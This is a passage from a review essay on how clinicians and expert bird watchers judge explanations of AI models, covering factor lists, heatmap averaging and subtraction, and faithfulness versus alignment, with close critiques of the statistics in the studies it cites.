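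The score ignores extra factors in the explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues chose this because they wanted to know whether their short explanation had left out something clinicians cared about. In the invented deterioration case, the explanation that perfectly described the model matched three of the clinician's five factors, so it scores 60% and counts as "similar". If it also listed ten technical measurements that the clinician had never heard of, it would still score 60%, but its precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/14, or about 21%. An explanation that listed every finding in the record would score 100%.

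Even as a measure of missed factors, the 71% is hard to interpret. The program always shows at least half of the findings, so it will match part of a clinician's list by chance. Suppose a case has ten findings, the program shows five, and the clinician has named four. Five findings picked at random would include at least two of the four, and so count as "similar", 74% of the time. If the clinician had named three or five, the figure would be 50%. Kyrimi and colleagues tested whether more than half of the answers counted as "similar", which does not rule out chance. A fairer test would have compared the findings the program showed with random lists of the same length.

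The factors a clinician lists may also differ from what they want to read in an explanation. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts wrote explanations of diagnoses and rated explanations shown to them. They often argued for a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives, yet gave low scores to explanations that did the same. They also often listed symptoms, and explanations that did this scored better, but still lower than the experts' frequent use of them would suggest.

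The explanation matched the clinicians' reasoning but did not significantly raise their trust in each prediction, rated on a seven-point scale (p = 0.82). They also planned the same next steps as before. For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation rated the risk higher than matched colleagues who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). For patients without it, the explanation did not significantly improve risk assessments (p = 0.98). One result just below 0.05 among several tests is weak evidence of a benefit.

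Explanations had little chance to make a difference in this study. The researchers kept only cases that the model predicted correctly, and the predictions almost always agreed with what the clinicians expected. The clinicians were very experienced, and many found the explanation too wordy, especially its third level. Most importantly, the study compared having an explanation with having none. To measure the effect of omitting an expected factor, the researchers would have had to show some clinicians an explanation that included the factor and others an explanation of the same prediction that left it out.

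### Intensive-care staff and conflicting explanations

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Australian researchers Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues came closer to this by showing clinicians two explanations of the same correct alert. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care, half of them with more than 20 years' experience. The tool in the interviews predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm.

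The interviewers used two scenarios built from real patient data. In each, two explanation methods listed their three highest-ranked factors. In the first scenario, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, and the other did not list it. In the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Because every list had three places, the list that left out the vital sign in the first scenario had another factor in its place, so that scenario mixed a missed factor with an added one.

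The disagreement did not trouble most clinicians. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they would consider it alongside everything else they knew. An imperfect list of factors does less harm if the next step is to examine the patient anyway. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding the cause was the staff's job. Three said different pieces of evidence can lead to the same clinical decision.

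Their tolerance depended on the alerts being accurate, since repeated false alarms would make staff stop trusting the tool. The explanations also had to make clinical sense, and 12 participants said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own reasoning. Three warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could leave them less certain.

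Clinicians also objected to some familiar factors. Ten participants preferred information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, to routine facts. A senior nurse said staff already know that patients who stay longer are at higher risk, so listing length of stay adds little. Even when a feature is well known, medically sensible and used by the model, a clinician can therefore object to it because it doesn't help.

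These findings come from conversations about a prototype, and the numbers show how many clinicians raised a point, not how many would have agreed with it. Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so a poor explanation never led anyone to a wrong conclusion. The tool used routine hospital data, so intensive-care staff would probably have recognised all the competing factors. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), which studied clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, reports much less tolerance for factors that make no sense. Trust fell sharply and immediately when the tool gave a feature an illogical weight. Clinicians may therefore accept a plausible list that disagrees with their own but reject one that includes an illogical factor.

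### Factors left out and factors the model never had

Nine of the Australian participants wanted information beyond physiological data, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. Clinicians in Bangladesh made a similar complaint about a tool for assessing risk in pregnancy. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) surveyed 14 health professionals there, all with less than five years of clinical experience. Three worked in obstetrics and gynaecology, and most of the others in general practice or internal medicine.

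Their model learned from 1,014 records containing basic measurements such as age, blood pressure, blood sugar, body temperature and heart rate. The researchers added as features a risk score calculated from 12 rules based on obstetric guidelines and a score for access to healthcare in each region of Bangladesh. For a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk case, each participant compared three presentations: the rules with SHAP scores and the clinical measurements, SHAP scores without the rules, and the predicted risk with almost no context.

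Participants preferred the fullest presentation in 30 of 42 answers (71.4%), although the share fell to 8 of 14 for the high-risk case. This version had both more information and a different kind of reasoning, so the preference does not show which of the two they valued. When asked whether they would trust the explanations in practice, participants answered "yes" in 54.8% of cases, "maybe" in 31.0% and "no" in 14.3%. Each person answered three times, so these are percentages of answers, not of clinicians. On average, participants rated clarity at only about 3 out of 5.

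Asked in the same survey what was missing, participants named obstetric history (including the number of previous births and any complications), how far along the pregnancy was, the baby's heart rate and ultrasound findings, and changes over time. Yesmin and colleagues acknowledge that their data contained neither obstetric history nor the stage of pregnancy. They write that the missing obstetric data reduced confidence, which is plausible, but they had no model that included those data for comparison.

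SHAP ranked access to healthcare as the model's most important feature. Yesmin and colleagues had generated the healthcare access scores from public regional statistics, so the ranking may reflect how they constructed the data more than any real risk to mothers. The ranking could describe the model accurately and still mislead a clinician about a patient. Yesmin and colleagues do not report whether anyone objected to it.

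If an explanation leaves out obstetric history, a clinician reading it cannot tell why. There are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the factor is absent | What would help |
|---|---|
| The model used it, but the explanation omitted it | A longer or more faithful explanation |
| The model had it but gave it little weight | Checking whether the model or the clinician is right |
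| The model can use it, but this patient's record is blank | Entering the missing information |
| The model has no such input | Collecting the data and building a new model |

Only the first of the four is a fault in the explanation. If designers respond to the complaint in Bangladesh by adding obstetric history to the display, clinicians will think that the model has considered it. Recall against a clinician's list penalises all four in the same way, unless the researchers limit what the clinician can name. Kyrimi and colleagues largely did this by asking clinicians to rank the information available in each case. This made the comparison fairer to the explanation, but the score could not show when the case itself lacked an important factor.

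Clinicians seem willing to accept that a model lacks some information if they know what is missing. Intensive-care and emergency clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) recognised that a model cannot take in a patient's whole context. Clearly stating which features the model uses was one way to earn their trust, and it would also help them decide which patients to use it for. In the design study *Explainable recommendation*, one participant added an on-screen warning about gaps in the patient's record, so that a doctor would know the explanation was incomplete. But the kidney and obstetric clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* withheld trust where a judgement depended on physical signs or a patient's own experience that the model could not observe.

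Clinicians do not always notice what a model leaves out. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested this with 23 health professionals and a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The tool considers the likely severity of COVID-19, but not emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment. In two of the ten invented cases, the patient needed admission because of such an emergency, and the tool wrongly advised discharge. The case descriptions mentioned the patient's recent chemotherapy, which the tool did not use, but 15 of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice in the first case and 11 did in the second. When the advice was right, participants made the correct decision almost 90% of the time.

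The first of these cases came with only a risk score, and the second added an explanation listing the contributing features. The error rate was lower in the second case, but the explanation may not be the reason, because the patients were different and everyone saw the cases in the same order. Nearly half of the participants still agreed to send the second patient home, and the list they were shown did not include the reason for admission.

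## Expert bird watchers rating heatmaps that cover more or fewer field marks

Birdwatching is a convenient subject for studying what experts want from a heatmap. Field guides describe field marks, which are visible features, such as a wing bar or the shape of a white face patch, that distinguish a species from similar ones. Experienced bird watchers know which regions a heatmap should cover and can see at once when it skips one or colours plain feathers.

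*User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification* (Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani, 2022) reports two experiments with expert bird watchers. The team tried several networks and explanation methods on bird photographs and found that the heatmaps far too often missed features that bird guides describe as important, and occasionally highlighted areas that the guides do not. The team then changed how the heatmaps were made in two ways and asked bird watchers to rate the old and new versions on the same photographs.

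### Why a network can ignore a reliable field mark

Training adjusts a neural network until it classifies the birds correctly. If a wing bar is enough to separate two species in the training photographs, also using the ring around the eye adds little accuracy, however reliable that ring is. Training starts from random settings, so a second network may use the eye ring instead.

In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same data, changing only the random starting settings. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affected a network's answer. Bird watchers use two field marks to tell the species in question from similar ones, and each network had found only one of them. Each heatmap therefore left out a mark that bird watchers use, but it may have described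 its network correctly.

### Averaging and subtracting heatmaps

To recover the missing marks, Soltani and colleagues trained the same type of network 11 times, made a LIME heatmap from each one and averaged the scores pixel by pixel. In an invented example, six of the networks rely on the wing bar, five on the eye ring, and one of the 11 also responds to a plain patch on the belly. If each network gives a score of 1 to whatever it uses, the averages are 0.55 for the wing bar, 0.45 for the eye ring and 0.09 for the belly. The averaged heatmap shows both marks and almost no belly, whereas a heatmap from a single network would show only one mark and might show the belly just as strongly. Averaging also smooths out the slight differences between LIME runs, which arise because LIME alters the image at random. The researchers saw similar results with 7 to 15 networks.

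The averaged heatmap describes the whole group of networks. If software used only one of them to identify birds, the heatmap would include marks that this network does not use. A bird watcher might then expect the software to identify a bird whose wing is hidden, even though its network depends on the wing bar.

The researchers' second change was to subtract the heatmap of a similar species:

score shown = score for the actual species − score for the similar species

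Both heatmaps come from the same photograph. The common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye are ducks with a white face patch, which is round in the common goldeneye and crescent-shaped in Barrow's. Suppose the dark head scores 0.6 as evidence for either species, while the round patch scores 0.8 for the common goldeneye and 0.1 for Barrow's. Subtracting the Barrow's scores from the common goldeneye scores leaves 0 for the head and 0.7 for the patch. The head is a true feature of the bird, but it doesn't help distinguish the two species. The program can subtract the scores for the species the network ranks second, but in this study the researchers specified which species to subtract.

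### Higher ratings but no better identification

Soltani and colleagues recruited expert bird watchers from mailing lists that report rare sightings in Southern California. They analysed responses from 26 people in the averaging experiment, with a median of 15 years' experience, and from 19 others in the subtraction experiment, with a median of 13 years. Each experiment used 24 photographs of ten species, chosen as five easily confused pairs: two goldeneyes, two grebes, two grosbeaks, two towhees and two buntings. Participants saw every photograph twice, once beside its ordinary LIME heatmap and once beside the changed one.

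Each time, the bird watchers picked the species from the list of ten and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the highlighting emphasised the areas they thought important for identification, and that they would recommend it to help identify the bird. The table gives median ratings and average accuracy, with p-values corrected for the three comparisons in each experiment.

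| Experiment | Measure | Ordinary heatmap | Changed heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Emphasises important areas | 4.0 | 5.5 | below 0.001 |
| Averaging | Would recommend | 3.0 | 5.0 | below 0.001 |
| Averaging | Correct identifications | 90.1% | 91.3% | above 0.99 |
| Subtraction | Emphasises important areas | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.014 |
| Subtraction | Would recommend | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
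| Subtraction | Correct identifications | 84.9% | 86.0% | above 0.99 |

Bird watchers clearly preferred the averaged heatmaps, but averaging both restores field marks and makes stray patches fainter, so it is impossible to tell which change they liked. Soltani and colleagues think both contributed. Counting the marks and stray patches on each photograph might have helped separate the two effects, since averaging presumably restored more marks in some photographs than in others.

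The stray patches were also mild, usually covering parts of the bird that guides consider unimportant. The photographs were good and plentiful enough for most networks to have error rates below 2%, and the researchers never saw a heatmap focus on water or trees. Every bird watcher would have recognised the added body parts, so the experiment does not show how experts react to unfamiliar features.

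The subtraction result is more informative about omission. The bird watchers rated these heatmaps higher even though they left out true features of the bird, which suggests that experts accept the loss of features that do not help them decide. Such features may not count as missing by the bird watchers' standard, because they were asked about areas important for identification and the list of ten species always included the bird's closest lookalike. A dark head shared by both ducks was arguably an added feature, and subtraction removed it. Subtraction also removes any stray patch that counts equally toward both species, so the bird watchers may again have preferred these heatmaps partly because they were cleaner.

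Which features an explanation can leave out depends on the alternatives the expert is considering. Pazzani and colleagues recorded a birding expert identifying a Bell's vireo, a small greyish songbird. The expert first pointed out that its legs and bill were thicker than a warbler's, which made it a vireo, and then used the faint markings around the eye to decide which vireo. Subtracting another vireo's heatmap would probably remove the highlighting on the bill, which would suit someone choosing between the two vireos but not someone who thought the bird might be a warbler. The rheumatology specialist who wanted larger decision trees had eight possible diagnoses to consider, and may have needed features that would be useless for choosing between two.

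The higher-rated heatmaps did not measurably improve identification, but they had little chance to in these experiments. Participants already knew the birds well, could always look at the plain photograph and saw each bird twice. Soltani and colleagues point out that a bird watcher may know that the face patch separates the two goldeneyes but forget which species has the round one. A heatmap cannot correct this likely mistake. The ratings therefore measure whether bird watchers accept the highlighting, and are little evidence of whether it improves their decisions.

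### Labelled arrows and explanations modelled on experts'

Pazzani and colleagues argue that explanations of image models should look like the ones experts give each other. In several years of reading bird guides and journals in radiology and ophthalmology, they found no heatmaps explaining how to classify an image, except in work on deep learning. Experts use arrows and text to show where a region is and say what is interesting about it. The researchers propose a version of Turing's imitation game as the eventual test, in which an explanation succeeds if people cannot tell it from a human expert's.

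Twenty-one expert bird watchers rated different kinds of annotation on the same two statements as before. Labelled arrows, like those in a guidebook, got median ratings of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for being worth recommending. Grad-CAM heatmaps got 3 and 2. These differences are much larger than those produced by averaging or subtraction, but the arrows had labels and also pointed to the right field marks, which an automatic heatmap often misses.

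A second experiment separated the effect of labels from the effect of feature choice. In it, 336 university students who were not expert bird watchers had to learn to distinguish three pairs of similar species. After each guess, all the students were told the right answer. One group also saw labelled arrows, another saw a heatmap, and a third got no explanation. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand to highlight the same features as the arrows. Students with heatmaps needed about as many attempts to reach nine correct answers out of ten as students with no explanation, while students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer for every pair.

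Showing the right regions was not enough for beginners. Someone who doesn't know about the goldeneyes' face patches may look at a highlighted face and not know what to notice. Experts can often supply the label themselves, so the result may not apply to them. In addition, no group in this experiment saw a heatmap with a mark missing or a stray patch added.

Explanations that imitate experts can also be less faithful to the model. Pazzani and colleagues want the explanation to report both field marks even when a network uses only one, for users who care more about distinguishing the birds than about how the network operates. That makes sense in a teaching tool, but in a tool that names birds or diagnoses patients, an explanation could resemble an expert's while hiding what the model relies on.

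As an intermediate step, they suggest scoring the overlap between the highlighted region and one marked by experts, using a measure such as the Dice coefficient. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. This is F1 applied to areas, so it does not distinguish missed areas from added ones either.

### Non-experts judging stray and missing highlights

Soltani and colleagues cite *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that highlighting irrelevant areas makes a system seem less accurate. In that experiment, Nourani's team showed 60 students a simulated program that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Some students saw highlights on telling features such as eyes, ears and paws. Others saw them mainly on the background or nondescript fur, and the rest saw none. The team drew the highlights by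 hand and fixed the program's accuracy at either 70% or 95%.

After reviewing 40 photographs, the students predicted whether the program would get each of 50 new ones right, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen the meaningless highlights predicted significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups. They also estimated significantly lower accuracy than students who had seen no highlights. Meaningful highlights did not raise perceived accuracy compared with no highlights.

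However, the meaningless highlights coloured trees and plain fur and also left out the eyes and ears, so either fault could have caused the drop in perceived accuracy. The students were not specialists, although almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog. The study measured how accurate they thought the program was, not whether they would rely on it.

Related work counts the two faults separately by comparing heatmaps with regions that people marked in advance. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) built the first version of one such benchmark by asking ten people to outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. None was an expert in the subjects shown. Separately, two electrical engineers and two physicians marked important words in articles about their own fields. The researchers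 then tested LIME on the photographs and found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. LIME highlighted many areas that people considered irrelevant, such as patches beside a cat, and missed much of what they had marked. These figures measure alignment with the outlines, not which fault bothered people more.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked 200 crowdworkers to rate Grad-CAM heatmaps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Ratings correlated more strongly with how well a heatmap matched the regions annotators had marked (0.43) than with how well it matched the animal's full outline (0.27). Annotators tended to mark the faces of living things, so the workers may have cared more about whether a heatmap covered the face than whether it covered the whole body.

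The researchers then separated heatmaps that highlighted a lot of background from heatmaps that missed a lot of the animal. They concluded that workers were more critical of missed areas than of added ones. This is the most direct comparison of the two faults in the heatmap studies, but the analysis does not support their conclusion well. For each group, they fitted a line showing how the size of the error changed with the rating. The slope was −0.306 for missed areas and −0.121 for added ones, but the steeper slope could just mean that missed areas varied more in size.

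Suppose ratings fall from 9 to 3 in both groups, while the error for missed areas rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the error for added areas rises only from 0.1 to 0.2. An extra 0.1 of added area then lowers the rating by six points, while an extra 0.1 of missed area lowers it by only 1.5. These hypothetical workers are much harsher on added areas, even though the line for missed areas is four times as steep when error is plotted against rating, which seems to suggest the opposite.

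Some ratings are also evidence against the researchers' conclusion. No worker rated any heatmap below 3, even when the picture showed several animals and the heatmap highlighted only one. The researchers suggest that workers may have looked less carefully at incomplete heatmaps. They also warn that their results may not apply to experts.

### Later heatmap studies with medical experts

More recent studies have asked medical experts about heatmaps without separating the effects of missed and added areas. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists mark the relevant areas on scans of patients with a muscle disease and comment on a model's heatmaps. The heatmaps were not anatomically specific enough and had limited clinical use. The radiologists rated their satisfaction with and trust in the explanations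 as a whole, so we can't tell from the ratings how much each kind of error mattered.

In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) asked 21 specialists to rate how well the highlighted regions of eye scans agreed with the model's diagnosis. This single rating covered both leaving out expected regions and including unexpected ones. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist had already screened the heatmap methods for anatomically implausible highlighting, which probably removed some of the worst added regions before the other specialists saw them.

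*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* describes a better set of questions. Three radiologists reviewed 912 images and judged separately whether each heatmap missed a worrying region and whether it highlighted anything irrelevant. Researchers can use these answers to count each fault, but they would also need a rating of each heatmap to measure how the fault affects acceptance.

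Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanation types they saw. One objected that the heatmap highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries more than neighbouring areas, "which are the most dangerous from a surgical point of view". Like the bird watchers, this surgeon found obvious features of little use and wanted the heatmap to cover the places where a mistake was likely.

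## Doctors choosing between familiar and faithful explanations

The bird watchers judged heatmaps by the field marks they knew, and nobody told them how well each heatmap described the network. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave their participants that information in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students highlighted images, each with a faithfulness score, and varied this score separately from alignment. They concluded that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople on faithfulness, but their data support the claim about experts much better than the claim about laypeople.

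### Two butterfly tasks and one X-ray task

Doctors and students differ in many ways besides medical knowledge, so simply comparing them would have been hard to interpret. Han and colleagues therefore added two butterfly tasks that most people can't do but can easily learn, and chose which participants to teach.

In one task, participants had to tell male monarch butterflies from females. Males have thin veins and black spots on the hindwings, while females have thick veins and no spots. The researchers taught these differences only to the students, which made the students the experts and the doctors the laypeople. In another task, participants had to tell monarchs from viceroys, which have horizontal lines on the hindwings, and the researchers taught both groups how to do it. The last task used chest X-rays showing either lobar pneumonia, which appears as a white area in one lobe of the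 lung, or pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), which appears as a darker area. The researchers taught neither group for this task, because the doctors had learned it in medical school.

If task knowledge is what matters, the students should behave like experts with the male and female monarchs and like laypeople with the X-rays. The doctors should do the opposite, and the two groups should agree about the viceroys.

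Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction for it. They imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which models to recommend. For each model, they chose one of five answers, which the researchers scored from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it), with 0 as neutral. The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model, so that their opinion of one model would not affect their opinion of the next.

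The explanation consisted of a highlighted region and a number called the F-score, which is unrelated to F1. As in LIME, an explanation here is a simple model that imitates the real one on altered copies of the image. The F-score is the share of those copies on which the two models give the same or a similar output, so 0.95 means they agree on 95 out of 100.

Each task showed four images, one for each combination of a high or low F-score with an aligned or unaligned highlight. The researchers made up the models. They drew the highlights in Adobe Illustrator, assigned extreme F-scores such as 0.95 and 0.05, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

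### How much each group's trust changed

The table gives average differences in trust. "Right region" means the highlight covered the part of the image that experts use. Bold marks the differences that Han and colleagues reported as statistically significant.

| Task and group | People kept | Right minus wrong region, high F-score | Right minus wrong region, low F-score | High minus low F-score, right region | High minus low F-score, wrong region |
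|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch sexes, students (experts) | 22 | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Monarch sexes, doctors (laypeople) | 20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
| Monarch or viceroy, students (experts) | 19 | **1.63** | **1.47** | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Monarch or viceroy, doctors (experts) | 20 | **1.25** | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | 17 | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
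| X-rays, students (laypeople) | 18 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The highlighted region mattered a great deal to every expert group and hardly at all to the laypeople. When the F-score was high, moving the highlight from the wrong region to the right one raised the doctors' trust in an X-ray model by 1.81 points, nearly half the scale. Averaged over both F-scores, the region's effect on trust was about 0.1 points for both doctors and students as laypeople, but about 1.5 for doctors judging X-rays and 1.3 for students judging the sex of monarchs as experts. Since the same people responded so differently in the two roles, being a doctor or a student can't explain the result.

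The written answers fit this pattern. One student relied on the F-score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", while a doctor considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

The evidence that laypeople follow faithfulness is thin. It comes mainly from doctors judging the sex of butterflies, and only one of their two differences was significant. Students judging X-rays barely responded to the F-score. Knowledge seems to have made people care about the region without making them care much less about the F-score. The F-score's average effect on the doctors was about 0.6 points as laypeople and 0.5 as X-ray experts. Its average effect on the students was about 0.2 as laypeople and 0.3 as experts.

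### Checking the filter and the statistics

Han and colleagues analyzed answers only from experts who had classified all four images correctly, which excluded five of the 22 doctors from the X-ray analysis. Some participants may rarely have read chest X-rays, because the researchers recruited by emailing every doctor at an eye and ear hospital and every radiologist at a general hospital. The remaining doctors knew the answer before they saw the explanation. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis need a model more and are less able to tell whether a highlight is in the right place, but the filter removed anyone whose uncertainty had led to a mistake.

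According to the paper, the researchers kept only laypeople who had classified all four images incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers gets all four wrong one time in 16, so only one or two of 22 guessers should have qualified. Yet the analysis kept 20 doctors as laypeople for the butterflies and 18 students as laypeople for the X-rays. Perhaps participants could answer "don't know", or perhaps the paper misstates the rule.

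The paper also misprints its threshold for statistical significance. The researchers ran 36 tests and divided the usual 0.05 by 36 to allow for chance findings, which gives about 0.0014, not the 0.0001 they report. The error does not affect their conclusions, because all 12 results they marked as significant, including three comparisons between the groups, pass the correct threshold, and no unmarked result does.

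If the threshold really were 0.0001, six of the 12 effects would miss it, including the only significant effect of the F-score on laypeople (p = 0.00077) and the effect of the region at a low F-score in three of the four expert groups. The effect of the region at a high F-score would still meet it in all four.

Two other errors affect the X-ray results. The appendix reports the same test statistics for the effect of the region (5.78 and 4.5) for the doctors as for the viceroy task, although the averages and group sizes differ, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. The students' averages of 0.32 and 0.09 are impossible for 18 people giving whole-number scores, but possible for all 22 students. The effect on experts is probably real, because it appeared in every expert group, but the exact p-values for the X-rays are unreliable.

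### An unaligned highlight contained both faults

The unaligned highlights left out the region that experts use and coloured one that they don't. As with the meaningless highlights on cats and dogs, the study cannot show which fault reduced trust more. A doctor who rated an X-ray model lower may have objected to the pneumonia being left unhighlighted, to irrelevant anatomy being highlighted, or to both.

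It would have helped to include two more images per task, one highlighting the pneumonia along with an irrelevant region and the other highlighting only part of the pneumonia. The experiment also had no unfamiliar features, because any doctor would recognise the wrongly highlighted anatomy.

### Bias or sensible use of knowledge

Han and colleagues think users should establish that an explanation is faithful before considering whether it makes sense. They suspect a cognitive bias in which strong domain knowledge leads experts to skip the first step. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) supports this concern by arguing more generally that, although a plausible explanation can raise trust in a single decision, some wrong decisions will always come with plausible explanations. If users trust those too, they lose the chance to catch the model's mistakes,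 and their trust in the whole system may eventually suffer.

Doctors approving a model also have good reason to care which region it uses, even if it is 97% accurate. A model that detects pneumonia from something outside the lung may fail at a hospital where that cue is missing. Researchers make similar judgments. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, combines the agreement between models' highlights and human explanations into an overall measure for comparing models. If that is a reasonable way to assess a model, checking the anatomy hardly makes a doctor biased.

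How useful this check is depends on the F-score. A high F-score means the highlight is good evidence of what the model uses, so a knowledgeable reviewer should care very much whether the region is right. If the score is close to zero, the highlight is almost no evidence about the model and its position should not matter, so an ideal reviewer would have zeros in the low F-score column.

The values in the experts' columns range from 0.95 to 1.47. Lowering the F-score from near 1 to near 0 reduced the effect of the region by only 10% to 39%, depending on the group. The small size of this reduction is the best evidence for a bias. However, the effect fell in all four expert groups, and it fell most among the doctors judging X-rays. These doctors also trusted a model 0.82 points less when the highlight was right but the F-score was low, although this difference narrowly missed the corrected threshold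 (p = 0.0026). They may have used the F-score, but much less than they should have. Han and colleagues did not test whether the effect of the region depended on the F-score, so the pattern could be due to chance.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the claim that laypeople were right to focus on faithfulness. Their only significant reaction was to trust a model 0.80 points more when a highlight on the wrong region had a high F-score. A high score there confirms that the model relies on the wrong part of the butterfly. The doctors could not have known this, but their trust rose for the models whose fault was best documented.

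Long medical experience also probably doesn't cause any bias there is, because students who had just learned about hindwing spots reacted to the highlighted region almost as strongly as doctors did with X-rays. Teaching the students which part of the wing matters and then showing them highlighted wings may have suggested what to compare.

Participants had further reasons to give the F-score little weight. Han and colleagues had devised it, and the doctors had only a short introduction to it. The field has no agreed measure of faithfulness, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also notes, so doctors who relied on anatomy instead of an unfamiliar score were not ignoring an established test. Participants may also have judged the model and its explanation as one product. A hospital could reasonably reject a tool that keeps highlighting the wrong part of the lung, even if the underlying model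 is sound.

Medical experts can distinguish a familiar explanation from a faithful one when a study gives them the chance. *MiMICRI* (2024) describes a tool that explains a heart-scan model by combining parts of different scans and showing how the prediction changes. One expert complained that some combined images did not look like they came from a real person, but blamed the way the tool made them and accepted the underlying idea.

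### Evidence since 2023

No direct replication appears to have been published. The related studies help show how far the result might extend to real models, but unlike Han and colleagues, they did not vary faithfulness and alignment independently for experts.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a much weaker link between alignment and trust. Clinicians chose the visual characteristics that supported their diagnosis of a skin lesion and later saw those that an AI system had identified. The researchers measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient and compared it with the clinicians' trust in the diagnosis, using only images on which clinician and system agreed. The correlation over 871 images was statistically significant but very small (0.087), and it was absent when clinicians saw the diagnosis without the explanation.

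The two results are compatible because Han and colleagues contrasted a clearly right region with a clearly wrong one, whereas the overlap in the melanoma study varied naturally and the clinicians already agreed with the diagnosis. Doctors may react strongly when an explanation looks absurd but care little whether it matches three of their reasons or four. The heatmaps that seven radiologists reviewed for muscle disease were closer to the absurd case. The radiologists complained that the highlights were off target and incomplete, and Abbaspour Onari and colleagues report that five fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. The radiologists had no better heatmaps for comparison, so the highlighting may not have caused all of the distrust.

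*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) measured decisions instead of recommendations. Its 136 participants, of varying birding expertise, identified birds first alone and then with AI advice. The explanations were sometimes incorrect, even when the advice was right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), summarising what appears to be this experiment, reports that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. Comparing the explanations with prior knowledge seems to have protected the experts, which supports the more charitable view of the doctors. But an incorrect explanation in this study was one that did not fit the bird or the prediction. Experts can see that for themselves, whereas they cannot see whether a sensible explanation describes the model.

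Language models, which write fluent explanations of their own answers, have made that problem more pressing. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested such models on clinical questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. So a doctor who agrees with both the answer and the reasoning has little evidence of how the model reached the answer.

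Han and colleagues wanted simple faithfulness scores for users, and later work suggests that some kind of score can help people. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), users judged whether a model's answers about images were correct. On one set of questions, showing a quality score with each explanation improved their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%. The score combined how well the explanation matched the image with how well it distinguished the answer from alternatives. It did not measure whether the explanation reflected the model's own process, and the participants were not doctors judging medical images.

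## Clinicians faced with features they do not know

Clinicians who saw an experimental tool for cachexia had much less to check it against than the doctors who judged highlighted X-rays, who could compare the highlighting with anatomy they had learned in medical school. Cachexia is a potentially fatal syndrome in which patients, often with cancer, lose muscle and sometimes fat. Doctors can recognise cancer-related cachexia only after symptoms appear, so a group of European partners is developing a deep-learning model to detect it earlier in people with lung cancer.

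### Organ measurements that most clinicians could not use

The model works from PET/CT scans, which show the structure of the body and how much sugar its tissues take up. Its features are measurements of the organs, muscles and fat, which a program called MOOSE outlines on each scan. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany and showed them a mock-up of a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. The mock-up listed the five features that had contributed most to the prediction, with percentages, beside a much longer list in the same order. The features included the pancreas, torso fat and the iliopsoas, a muscle that runs from the lower spine to the thigh.

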